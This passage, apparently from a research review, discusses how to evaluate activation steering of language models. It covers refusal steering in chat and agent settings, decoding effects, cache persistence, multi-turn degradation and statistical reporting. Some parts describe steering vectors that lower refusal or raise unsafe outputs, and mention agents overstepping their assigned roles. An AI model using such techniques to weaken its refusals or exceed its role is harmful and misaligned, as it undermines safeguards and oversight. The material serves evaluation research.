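| Qwen2.5-3B | Raises refusal | −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Lowers refusal | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lowers refusal | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Raises refusal | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Raises refusal | −886 | – |

*Differences in half-effect strength, from the revised version of Pinto's study. A negative number means that the agent needed less steering.*

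Gemma-3-12B needs far larger strengths than Llama in both settings, and the units differ between models, so the table doesn't show that the agent format matters hundreds of times more for Gemma-3-12B. Dividing a model's half-effect strength in one setting by its half-effect strength in the other removes the units and allows a rough comparison between models.

Pinto also tested whether the two settings differ more in how much steering they need or in how large an effect steering can have. Moving the chat curve sideways matched the agent results better than stretching it vertically in all five combinations checked, or in four under a stricter rule. However, the sideways gap between the curves varies along their length, so the half-effect strength describes it only at the midpoint.

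Estimating a midpoint takes more data than calculating a ratio. Pinto required at least five strengths in each setting, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the midpoint between them. Only one of 25 combinations that the first version had tested in both settings met the requirements for the number and range of strengths. The first version reports no ratio for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and a third model because it tested too narrow a range of strengths. With a wider range, Pinto could calculate ratios in every combination tested.

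### A case that Pinto excluded

Pinto excluded two of the eight combinations from the conclusions. In one, OLMo-2-7B with a vector that raises refusal, strong steering made the text incoherent. At the highest strength, none of the 200 chat answers was coherent, so the program dropped that strength from the chat curve but kept it in the agent curve, where two of the 200 answers were coherent.

Those two answers had far too much influence. The fitting method gives more weight to points with less uncertainty. The program couldn't calculate an uncertainty from so few answers, so it used the smallest value allowed, which gave a point based on two answers as much weight as the most precise points in the curve. The other six combinations passed a check for this problem. Starling-7B, the second exclusion, failed a separate test of whether the steering vector still separated the two settings better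 than random vectors at the strengths in question.

### Explanations that Pinto rejected

The shift might have had a trivial cause, and Pinto tested three candidates:

- **Larger activations.** If the agent prompt makes the model's activations larger, the same vector is a smaller change relative to them. This would shift the half-effect strength in the same direction on every model, but the measured shifts go both ways.
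- **A head start.** The unsteered activations might already point partly along the vector, and more so in one setting than in the other. The measured differences in alignment did not reproduce the shifts.
- **Unequal delivery.** One unit of steering might move the activations further in one setting. Correcting for this changed the direction of none of the shifts, but the test covered only three combinations on two models.

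Agent transcripts are also longer, so the program adds the vector at more tokens, which could explain the shift. When Pinto steered matching parts of the text in both settings, the shift kept its direction and most of its size, so the extra tokens explain less than half of it.

These tests narrow the possible causes without identifying one. Pinto's attempts to predict the shift also failed. Pinto first predicted that steering would work better in agents that already refused less often than their chat versions, but Yi-1.5-9B had the largest drop in unsteered refusal and the weakest response to steering. The revised forecast used a measurement taken before the model generates any text. When Pinto predicted each of four models from the other three, this forecast explained 99.9% of the variation in the shifts, but only with one choice of scaling. With the other reasonable choices, it did worse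 than guessing the average. Pinto then recorded a prediction for a new model before testing it, and the prediction failed both of its criteria.

### How firm the result is

There is good evidence that the agent format changes how much steering a model needs. The shift is clear on several models, and the results with a wider range of strengths and with random vectors make it unlikely that a generic disturbance caused it. The evidence that the shift can go in either direction is weaker because it comes entirely from Llama-3.1-8B. Under a stricter rule about which strengths to include, Llama's shift is still positive, but its interval includes zero. Pinto considers the direction better established than the size. The way Pinto selected combinations also made positive shifts harder to observe, so they may be more common than one in six.

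The study has a single author and tested models with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters in a purpose-built environment with dummy tools, not on an established agent benchmark. For one of the combinations included in the conclusions, the records show only that at least 4% of the runs near the midpoint reached a fifth turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, at least 73% did. Some of the "agent" results may therefore describe how a model responds to an agent prompt more than how it behaves over a long task.

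### Greedy decoding in both settings

Pinto decoded greedily in both the chat and agent settings, and verified this for all 137,600 recorded runs of the revised study. The decoding rule therefore can't explain any difference between the settings. However, the study did not directly test agents that sample. Its intervals account for the choice of requests but not for the variation a user would see between repeated runs.

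The half-effect strength may be less sensitive to sampling than the effect at any single strength. In the two-token model, suppose that three prompts start with margins of −2, −3 and −4, and that each unit of steering adds 1. With greedy decoding, the share of target answers rises from 0% to 100% between strengths of 2 and 4. Sampling at temperature 1 gives a flatter curve, but both curves pass 50% at a strength of 3. At a strength of 1.5, however, the share is 0% with greedy decoding and 21% with sampling.

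This works because the margins are spread evenly around −3. If they were −2, −2 and −5, greedy decoding would pass 50% at a strength of 2, and sampling at about 2.8. An agent also makes many choices, each of which changes what it reads next, so the midpoint for a whole run could change with the decoding method even if the midpoint for each token did not.

A developer also cannot combine Pinto's comparison under greedy decoding with a separate chat experiment on sampling. For example, if the margin starts at −1 in chat and −3 in the agent, steering that adds 2 in both settings raises it to 1 in chat but only to −1 in the agent.

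| Decoding | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | +46 | +22 | 0.48 |

*Effect of the same invented vector on one prompt, in percentage points.*

With greedy decoding, the agent scaffold reduces the vector's effect from +100 in chat to 0. With sampling, it reduces the effect by only about half, from +46 to +22. The developer could not work out the +22 from the other three numbers and would have to run the agent with sampling to find it. No published study seems to have tested the same steered model in both settings under both decoding rules.

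### Steered agents that sample

The closest evidence comes from studies that sample text from agents but don't make the other three comparisons. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built a vector that controls how readily a model calls a tool. They ranked several thousand questions by the probability that the model would begin its reply with the tool-call marker, then subtracted the mean activation for the low-ranked questions from the mean for the high-ranked ones. Computing that probability doesn't require generating text, but a model can also start a tool call partway through a reply, so they generated text to measure the call rates.

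With sampled text from Qwen3-4B, the rate of tool calls rose steadily with steering strength in three test environments with one tool each, from near zero at −2 to between 79% and 100% at +3. In one environment, the model began to write malformed calls at +3. Steering also affected accuracy on obscure factual questions. The agent got 29% right without searching the web and 56% right when steering made it search about 1.1 times per question. Chen and colleagues averaged these results over three random seeds. With 200 questions, a 27-point gain is far too large to be sampling noise.

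In their results across five models, the effect of steering also depended on the unsteered rate. Without steering, the models called a tool on between 7% and 83% of questions. Steering at a strength of +2 raised the call rate to 100% on four models and to 82% on the fifth. This added 17 points for the model that already called tools most often and 75 points for the one that called them least. As with refusal, much of that gap arises because a model with a high unsteered rate has less room to increase.

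Steering can thus have large effects on agents that sample. But these agents usually needed one search to answer a question, and three runs per question are too few to study rare behaviour.

*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on longer tasks, in which several agents write software together. The goal was to stop one agent from doing another's job, as when a code reviewer rewrites the code. At every token, a small classifier estimated how likely the agent was to overstep its role, and the program scaled the steering strength to match. In one team based on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tasks in which any agent overstepped its role fell from 42.7% to 7.8%. The team also used 36% fewer tokens, because an agent that oversteps creates extra work for the others.

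All of these runs used a temperature of 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding. At that temperature, "Sorry" would open 93% of replies in the earlier example where its probability is 50%. The paper gives one figure per condition with no intervals, so the variation between runs is unknown. Its results show that the best steering strength depends on what a study measures. Steering at a constant full strength reduced lapses further, to 5.9% of tasks, but sometimes produced meaningless text, and the quality of the software fell from 0.838 to 0.821 on a scale from 0 to 1.

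An agent study can also use sampling to build the steering vector. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt every training task 16 times at a temperature of 0.7, then built vectors from the contrast between good and bad behaviour in those attempts. They tested the steered agents with greedy decoding on four benchmarks, including household tasks and online shopping. This is the same kind of mismatch as in Liu's medical study, where vectors built at different temperatures pointed in noticeably different directions.

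A single fixed vector lowered the average score on all three models tested, for example from 30.6 to 22.8 on Qwen3-8B. Within that average, success on the household tasks rose from 39.6% to 47.0%, while the shopping score fell from 46.3 to 20.7. A vector can therefore help an agent in one environment and seriously harm its performance in another under the same decoding rule. The researchers' method raised the average to 36.3. It builds a new vector for each task from similar past tasks and limits the vector's strength so that the next-token probabilities don't change too much.

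Greedy decoding may have made that improvement look larger than it would be with sampling. The method partly works by steering agents away from repeating the same command, a mistake that greedy decoding encourages. Sampling might break some of those loops without any steering, leaving fewer for the vector to prevent. Zhao and colleagues sampled many attempts for each training task, and doing the same on the test tasks would show how often sampling alone breaks the loops.

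An agent's first decision can also be a poor predictor of its success in the rest of the task. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steered model correctly chose to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline, and then whether it succeeded in the follow-up. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored 42.0% on the first decision, compared with 40.5% for giving the model written instructions. On the follow-up, the steered model scored 16.3% and the instructed one 24.5%. The steered model's 1.5-point lead on the first decision could be chance, but measuring only that decision would have missed its 8.2-point deficit on the follow-up.

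## Long answers and many turns

By the five-hundredth token of an answer, a steering vector can affect the next token in three ways. The program adds the vector again at the current position. The model also attends to earlier tokens, whose activations already contain the vector. Finally, the vector has influenced the text written so far, so the model would probably continue similarly even if the program stopped steering.

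### How earlier steering stays in memory

A model reads earlier tokens through attention. In each layer, it computes a key and a value from every token's activation. The current token supplies a query q, which the model compares with each key kⱼ to set the weight wⱼ of that token. It then averages the values:

output = Σⱼ wⱼ × valueⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The program stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. If it steers at layer 15, the keys and values it stores for all the layers above come from steered activations and stay in the cache for the rest of the conversation.

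If a matrix W turns activations into values, adding αv to a token's activation adds αWv to its value. When steered tokens receive a share s of the attention, the output shifts by roughly s × αWv, ignoring any change in the attention weights. Because attention averages the values, this shift can't grow beyond about αWv however long the text gets, but s can rise a great deal as steered tokens accumulate. For example, if attention is spread evenly and the prompt has 200 unsteered tokens, steered tokens receive 14% of the attention after 32 tokens and 94% after 3,000.

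Cached steering can build up only in the layers above the one where the program adds the vector, because that layer takes input only from the layers below it, which contain no steering. The fixed number of layers limits this buildup. Buildup through the generated text has no such limit, since each repetition of a phrase can make the next one more likely.

Some programs discard the cache and run the whole transcript through the model again at each turn, as Pinto's agent program did. If the vector is still on, the earlier tokens remain steered, because the model computes the same steered keys and values again, apart from rounding. The rerun may even steer more of the text than before, if the program now also adds the vector to user messages and tool results. To clear the old steering, a researcher would have to rerun the earlier text with the vector off and steer only the new tokens. Comparing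 that run with an ordinary one would show how much of a long-run effect comes from the cache and how much from the text.

### What happens over twenty turns

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations, with up to 300 tokens per reply. The vectors were meant to introduce a concept, such as islands or mathematical operations, and the later questions referred back to earlier replies. The researchers tested each method on 30 conversations spread over five concepts. They kept the cache throughout and decoded greedily with no repetition penalty. A larger model judged whether each reply contained the concept and was at least passably fluent.

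| Method | Contains the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Written instruction, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Neither | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

*Share of replies in the first three and last three turns, from Xenos and colleagues.*

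With ordinary difference-of-means steering, the concept appeared about as often at the end as at the start, but the surrounding text became incoherent. Counting only the concept would have made the effect look stable. With the written instruction, the model stayed fluent but gradually stopped following it.

Contrastive covariance steering, the researchers' own method, held up much better. It removes the parts of a vector along which other concepts, such as topic or writing style, also vary. Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts each number in the activation, fell in between. Xenos and colleagues say their method overtakes the written instruction by the end, but the nine-point lead is about the size of its standard error, which is 6 to 11 points depending on how similar replies within a conversation are.

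The researchers chose every steering strength by its results on the first turn. A weaker difference-of-means vector might have scored worse on that turn but better after 20. The researchers link the collapse to the persistent cache and report repetition loops. But each method kept both its cache and its own earlier text, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Greedy decoding probably made the loops worse, but it can't have caused them alone, because the unsteered model also used greedy decoding and stayed fluent.

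*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a test on Llama-3.3-70B, involving dismissive behaviour, in which repetition within each reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn under one steering method. That method displaced the activations by a constantly high amount over the whole conversation, so a growing push along the vector can't explain the rise. The accumulating text is an obvious candidate. In a second test, involving dishonesty, repetition stayed below 5% with every method, so this kind of decline isn't inevitable.

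### When a model recovers in mid-answer

Steering can also lose its effect during an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying. Then, although the steering vector was still active, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

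The researchers took their vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into many separate features. They asked the model 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and boosted one feature at every generated token. A judging model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. For each feature, the researchers set the strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

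Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and recovered in 3.8%. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 answers. Vectors built from Wikipedia articles gave Llama-3.3-70B a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the autoencoder isn't the cause of the recovery. Size may not explain the difference between models, since the test included only one large model and the models also differ in training and design. The judge also missed cases where a model drifted back to the question without saying so.

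To look for a cause, McKenzie and colleagues searched for features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. They found 26 and set them to zero during steering. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they zeroed random features of similar activity instead, the recovery rate was 4.2%. With nearly 4,900 answers in each of the two main conditions, the one-point fall in recoveries is unlikely to be due to chance, but most recoveries still occurred with the 26 features zeroed. About half of these features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the set is not a simple detector of off-topic answers.

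The off-topic text alone may be enough to make a model restart its answer. The researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic steered answer and let it continue, which removed the steering from both the cache and the new tokens. The unsteered copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for a steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Steering therefore makes self-correction rarer and less successful.

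It is less clear what keeps a steered model on topic afterwards. In another test, the researchers gave the steered model a relevant opening as long as the corrected passage and scored what it wrote next. These continuations averaged 30 points, compared with 9 without the opening and 55 for the text that followed real corrections. The researchers conclude that relevant text explains only about half of the improvement. But an answer counted as a real correction only if it improved, while the new continuations included both good and bad ones. This selection could account for some of the remaining half.

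McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.1 and varied the random seed, which implies sampling, but they don't report the temperature. The penalty may have made recoveries more likely by discouraging further mentions of the unwanted subject. A small evaluation could easily miss recoveries. If 3.8% of answers contain one, a set of 38 answers, one to each question, has a 23% chance of containing none.

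### Weakening the vector as the answer grows

If early steering shapes the text and late steering mostly damages it, a program could reduce the strength as it goes. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used this schedule for maths problems:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, and ω and k set how quickly the strength falls. With an initial strength of 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength is 79 at the second token, 25 at the third and below 1 at the ninth. A constant strength of 600 made Gemma-2-2B write "Since Since Since" instead of useful text.

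On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gemma-2-9B answered 22.3% correctly without steering, 49.1% with a decaying vector, and 48.7% with only the word "to" added after the question. The smaller Gemma-2-2B went from 5.8% to 16.8% with steering and 16.4% with the word "Since". The vector's main effect over those first few tokens was apparently to produce a good opening word, after which the model continued without help. Eight worked examples in the prompt did far better than either method, at 69.6% on the larger model. Xie ran each test once, at a temperature given as 0 in one place and 0.05 in another. The final result is also the best result from the search over values of k, so the steered scores are probably slightly too high.

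Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only one or five positions, starting from the last token of the prompt, and then stopped. They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. The short interventions often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to general ability, though continuous steering was stronger in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, schedules that faded the steering gradually or adapted it to the text didn't consistently beat a plain cut-off.

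The format tests show that brief steering at the start of a long answer can still affect its last line. The model had up to 4,096 tokens to solve a maths problem and had to state the result in a particular way on the last line. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments don't show whether the altered activations or the generated words carry the effect forward.

They also worked out how much stronger a single-token intervention must be to imitate a longer one. Suppose that several positions each receive a strength of λ. Steering only one of them needs a strength of about:

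β = λ × (attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on that one position)

Five positions with equal attention would require five times the strength. On OLMo 3 7B, this formula gave the strength at which one steered token best reproduced the attention output of 128 weakly steered ones. But equal attention output at one layer doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, so the researchers still chose their strengths by experiment. They tried additive strengths ten times apart, which may have been unfair to continuous steering because it has a narrower range of strengths between too weak and too strong.

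Zhu and Zhu generated all their text with greedy decoding, and their approach may be riskier under sampling. If steering only raises the probability of an opening such as "Sorry" from 40% to 60%, the model will refuse every time under greedy decoding. Under sampling at temperature 1, it will choose another opening in 40% of replies, with no later steering to return it to a refusal.

### Steering only the prompt

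Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, steered only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They trained each vector and its strength together instead of computing the vector as a difference of means. After the model has processed the prompt, such a vector can affect the answer only through the key-value cache and the text generated so far.

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Steering everywhere | Prompt only | Concept score, everywhere | Concept score, prompt only |
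|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% | 0.75 | 1.04 |

*Results on a short version of GSM8K, from Bao and colleagues. The concept score runs from 0 to 2 and also takes account of fluency and relevance.*

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. Steering four tokens lowered their scores by 19 to 29 percentage points, which is still a large drop for a vector unrelated to maths. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long, and on the two Gemma models the four steered tokens had a weaker effect than continuous steering. Their small share of the attention may be one reason, but Qwen2.5-32B did better with prompt-only steering even at this length. Continuous steering was also harder for a user to override by asking the model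 to avoid the concept.

Bao and colleagues argue that an ordinary steering vector can't simply be moved to the prompt, because the best direction for steering there is different. Zhu and Zhu did roughly this, often successfully, although they chose a new strength each time. Their tasks may have been easier to settle at the start. A refusal or a polite tone tends to continue once it has begun, whereas a model has to keep finding places to mention a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

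Intervening only once also saves time. Belitsky and colleagues edit the cache after the model has read the prompt. On their hardware, each token then took about 10 milliseconds, the same as without steering, compared with about 15 for ordinary activation steering.

### What a 32-token test leaves out

The token limit, like the temperature, is an evaluation setting that can determine which of these effects appear in a study's results. A very short test is reasonable when the opening of the output determines the behaviour. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), for example, measure a shift from English to Hindi by the probabilities of each language's tokens over the first three steps, though they also test whole tasks. But 32 tokens are only about 130 characters of English, and the passages McKenzie and colleagues used to study restarts were at least 500 characters long. A 32-token test would have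 recorded the off-topic opening and missed any later recovery.

Short tests can also miss breakdowns. Suppose that a steered model has a fixed chance h of falling into a repetition loop at each token and never gets out. The chance that it is in a loop by token n is then 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, the same formula as for a rare behaviour in repeated samples. If a researcher reads 100 answers of 32 tokens and finds no loops in those 3,200 tokens, h is below about 0.094% with 95% confidence. At that rate, 94% of answers would still break down within 3,000 tokens. The true rate could be far lower, but the test is too short to show this. The calculation also assumes that h stays fixed, whereas the conversations of Xenos and colleagues suggest that it can rise as the text gets longer.

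A length limit that is too low can also make steering look worse than it is. If a vector makes a model reason for longer, more answers will hit the limit before reaching a result and will be marked wrong.

Short tests can hide the difference between decoding rules. A model that starts repeating itself exactly will probably continue under greedy decoding, but under sampling an unlikely token may break the loop. The table below assumes that a model has a 0.1% chance per token of entering a loop under both rules, and that under sampling it also has a 1% chance per token of leaving one.

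| Position in the text | Greedy, no way out | Sampling, 1% chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Token 32 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Token 300 | 26% | 8.8% |
| Token 3,000 | 95% | 9.1% |

*Chance that the model is in a loop, with invented rates.*

Telling the two apart at token 32 would take thousands of answers. Real models will differ from this example, partly because sampling can also lead a model into nonsense that greedy decoding would avoid. Klerings and colleagues concluded from their brief test at temperature 0.7 that changing the decoding rule can't by itself prevent the degeneration that steering causes. However, their test used single sentences, and the 20-turn collapse was observed only under greedy decoding, so it is still unknown how quickly a steered conversation collapses under sampling.

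## What an evaluation should report

Published advice on testing steering vectors covers layers, training data, side effects and random seeds in some detail, but includes little on decoding. Saha and colleagues, who steer a model from English towards Hindi or Spanish, come closest to covering it. In their checklist, they ask other researchers to move the steered layers by one or two, paraphrase the training prompts, change which tokens count as Hindi, vary the number of directions, and repeat the work with several seeds. They don't list the decoding rule, although in the same passage they name decoding seeds among the things that can shift the measured gain. In a separate table of limitations, they recommend reporting "robustness across decoding policies", but don't specify which policies or how to compare them.

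Their own main scores come from a prefix of about eight tokens, produced by greedy decoding or teacher forcing. They argue that early token probabilities are fairly stable under different decoding choices. The first token's probabilities are the same by definition, but the stability weakens with each later token. They also found that the measured gain shrank as they widened the window from three tokens to ten, so an evaluation should report the window length too.

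*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, a much larger test suite with 15 metrics. One measures how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, eleven measure side effects on areas such as fluency, knowledge, maths, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and three cover prompts in other languages and dependence on the training data. The researchers ran 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, most of them at 14 strengths. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction did without also causing more side effects.

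SteerScope gets answers in three ways, but never uses two of them for the same measurement. The models write free text at temperature 1.0, and their answers to most multiple-choice questions come from logits. Greedy decoding is used only to measure sensitivity to the choice of training examples, to keep out sampling noise, but it may not make that metric more accurate. If the vector from one set of examples leaves a logit margin of −0.1 and the vector from another leaves +0.1, the greedy answer flips, while the probability at temperature 1 changes by only 5 points. The published settings include no top-p, top-k or penalty. The suite also has no agent tasks, and its jailbreak score is an average rate, which doesn't show how often a persistent user would succeed.

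### What a seed covers

Many researchers now repeat their experiments with several random seeds, but a seed can control different things. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes training seeds, which produce different models, from evaluation seeds, which produce different answers from the same model. Models trained with the same method but three different training seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a maths test. Testing only the first model would not have revealed this variation, however many evaluation seeds were used.

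Drawing a new set of example texts for a steering vector is the closest equivalent to changing the seed in training. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports two such draws. The resulting vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 on its two tasks and produced nearly the same change in behaviour. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) repeats its extraction with one further seed and finds broadly similar, but not identical, concepts. Both checks are useful for testing how the vector is built, but they don't measure how its effect depends on decoding.

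A paper may also report a seed interval for something other than its headline result. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) ran their method with five seeds and gave a 95% interval for how well the vector separates harmful from harmless prompts in the activations. They gave no interval for the behavioural result. Steering raised the share of answers that one safety classifier marked as unsafe from 51.0% to 69.2%, and the share that another marked as harmful from 1.0% to 2.9%. The test set had 104 prompts, so the second increase is two prompts. Their reproducibility table lists the seeds, layer, strength and classifiers, but no decoding rule.

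The variation across evaluation seeds also doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which the margins for USteer left out too. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images and video, calls the choice of prompts the main source of uncertainty and warns that its own three greedy runs can't show whether two models differ.

### A protocol that follows from the evidence

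No published standard combines the steps below. They are inferred from the experiments and calculations in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them together.

Researchers should first state what the result is for, since their other choices depend on it. The developer of a chat product needs the average effect at the product's settings. Someone who releases model weights needs to know the worst result across many attempts, because users can pick any temperature and try again. For an agent, the relevant result is the outcome of the task.

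The report should then give every decoding setting:

- the rule, temperature, top-p, top-k and any penalties, plus the beam width and length correction for beam search;
- the token limit, the stopping rule and the number of answers per prompt;
- the system prompt, and whether the model reasons before it answers;
- the numerical precision, batch size and software version;
- which tokens the program steers, and whether it keeps the key-value cache between turns.

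An evaluation should give the value of each decoding setting, even if it is the default, because defaults differ between models and can change with a software update. If the steering vector comes from text that a model sampled, the evaluation should also report the temperature used for that text.

An evaluation should test both the steered and unsteered models under greedy decoding and under the settings that users will get. Greedy decoding is useful because it needs only one answer per prompt and allows comparison with the many earlier studies that used only that method. When there is no single deployment setting, as with open-weight models, it is reasonable to test the developer's recommended settings and, separately, a higher temperature with no top-p cut-off.

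Researchers should also test several steering strengths under each decoding rule, because the curve of effect against strength can differ in shape as well as height. Comparing the rules at the same strength shows whether the effect carries over, while comparing them at each rule's best strength shows how well steering can work under each. If a vector does badly in the first comparison but well in the second, the developer only needs to retune its strength.

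The strength should be chosen on different prompts from those used to report the effect. Suppose 14 strengths all work equally well, and a researcher samples one answer to each of 200 prompts at each strength. If about half of the answers show the behaviour, the best-looking strength will appear about 6 points better than it is, by chance. With ten answers per prompt, the bias is about 2 points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind in SteerScope, where it should be small because they average 5,000 answers per strength. It could matter more for Guérand and Nguyen, who chose their final configuration using the same two classifier gains they reported. Saha and colleagues instead tune on held-out data. They limit how much answer quality the steered model may lose, then take the largest strength within those limits.

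An evaluation should measure coherence on the same answers as the behaviour, and at the length users will see. It should count unreadable answers as failures, or at least report them in a separate column. A test that doesn't require the model to generate text, such as multiple-choice accuracy, is also useful.

### Controls and null tests

An evaluation should report random-direction controls under both decoding rules. The number needed depends on the result of the first. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this for a related control, switching off randomly chosen attention heads. On one model, eight further random draws all gave results within about one point of each other, so a single draw would have been enough. On another, the effect varied greatly from draw to draw. The paper recommends one control when its effect is close to zero, and at least five when the effect is large or goes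 in an unexpected direction. The same rule seems sensible for steering vectors, though nobody has tested it on them.

SteerScope has a stricter variant of the random-vector control, which shuffles the labels on the training texts and then computes the difference of means as usual. The resulting vector is unrelated to the concept, but it points in a direction in which the model's activations vary, which a random vector may not. It tends to be short, so a fair comparison would rescale it to the length of the real vector.

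Another easy check is to compare the unsteered model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test. The researcher draws two sets of answers from the same model and analyses them as if one came from a changed model. If the analysis regularly finds an effect, something in the sampling, the judge or the statistics is wrong.

### Rare harms and agents

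For rare harms, researchers should report the chance of at least one failure in k answers for both the steered and unsteered models, as leak@k does for unlearning. They should choose k based on how many attempts a user could plausibly make. Sampling several answers to each request also shows which requests a model sometimes refuses and sometimes obeys, as Larsen's refusal flip rates did for unmodified models.

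Evaluations of agents should use the whole rollout as the unit of measurement. A study with 50 tasks, four rollouts per task and 20 steps per rollout contains 4,000 steps under each condition, but one early decision can determine all the steps that follow it. Counting each step as a separate observation would make the result look far more certain than it is. The main score should be the outcome of the task, with the rate of single actions, such as tool calls, as a secondary measure. Researchers should also report the turn limit and how many turns the rollouts took. For comparing an agent with chat, half-effect strengths are more informative than a ratio at one strength.

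### How many prompts and how many answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. For a steering effect measured on n prompts, with k sampled answers to each prompt from both the steered and the unsteered model, the formula becomes:

standard error = √((τ² + s²/k) / n)

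Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between prompts, and s² is the sampling variance of the difference between one steered and one unsteered answer. Suppose that τ is 0.30 and s² is 0.5. The second value is the highest possible for a yes-or-no score, so the calculation is cautious. With 200 prompts, the standard errors are:

- one answer per condition: √(0.59/200) = 0.054
- ten answers per condition: √(0.14/200) = 0.026
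- unlimited answers: √(0.09/200) = 0.021

Increasing the number of answers per prompt from one to ten halves the standard error. More answers barely help after that, because the result still depends on which 200 prompts the researcher picked. Using 400 prompts with ten answers each gives a standard error of 0.019, which is lower than unlimited answers to the original 200 would give.

In the formula, the part due to sampling depends only on the total number of answers, n × k, and the part due to prompts depends only on the number of prompts, n. For a fixed number of answers, spreading them over more prompts is therefore always better.

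| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.045 | ±8.9 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.026 | ±5.2 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.022 | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.018 | ±3.6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.017 | ±3.4 |

*Five ways to spend 2,000 answers per condition, with τ = 0.30 and s² = 0.5.*

Going from two answers per prompt to one gains almost nothing. With only one, the researcher can't tell how much of the variation between prompts is real and how much is sampling noise.

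New prompts aren't free, of course. Somebody has to write them and check that they test the right thing. If a new prompt costs C and a pair of answers costs c, the number of answers per prompt that gives the smallest standard error for the money is:

k = √((s²/τ²) × (C/c))

With the values above, ten answers per prompt is best when adding a prompt takes as many resources as generating 18 pairs of answers. If a prompt takes only as many as one pair, two or three answers are enough. Paraphrasing existing prompts is easy but a poor substitute for adding new ones, because paraphrases of one question tend to give similar results.

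Rare harms are an exception to this advice. A researcher needs at least 50 answers to a prompt to estimate the chance of at least one failure in 50 answers, unless they make assumptions about the prompt's failure rate.

By the same formula, an evaluation needs about 440 prompts with ten answers each, or 1,850 with one answer each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level. Agent studies are usually much smaller. With 50 tasks and four rollouts per condition, the standard error is 6.6 points, and the true effect must be about 18 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

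### Resampling by prompt

Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the analysis has to group them by prompt. Treating 200 prompts with ten pairs of answers each as 2,000 independent pairs gives a standard error of 0.017, when the correct figure is 0.026. With 100 pairs per prompt, the same calculation gives 0.005, about a quarter of the correct 0.022. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

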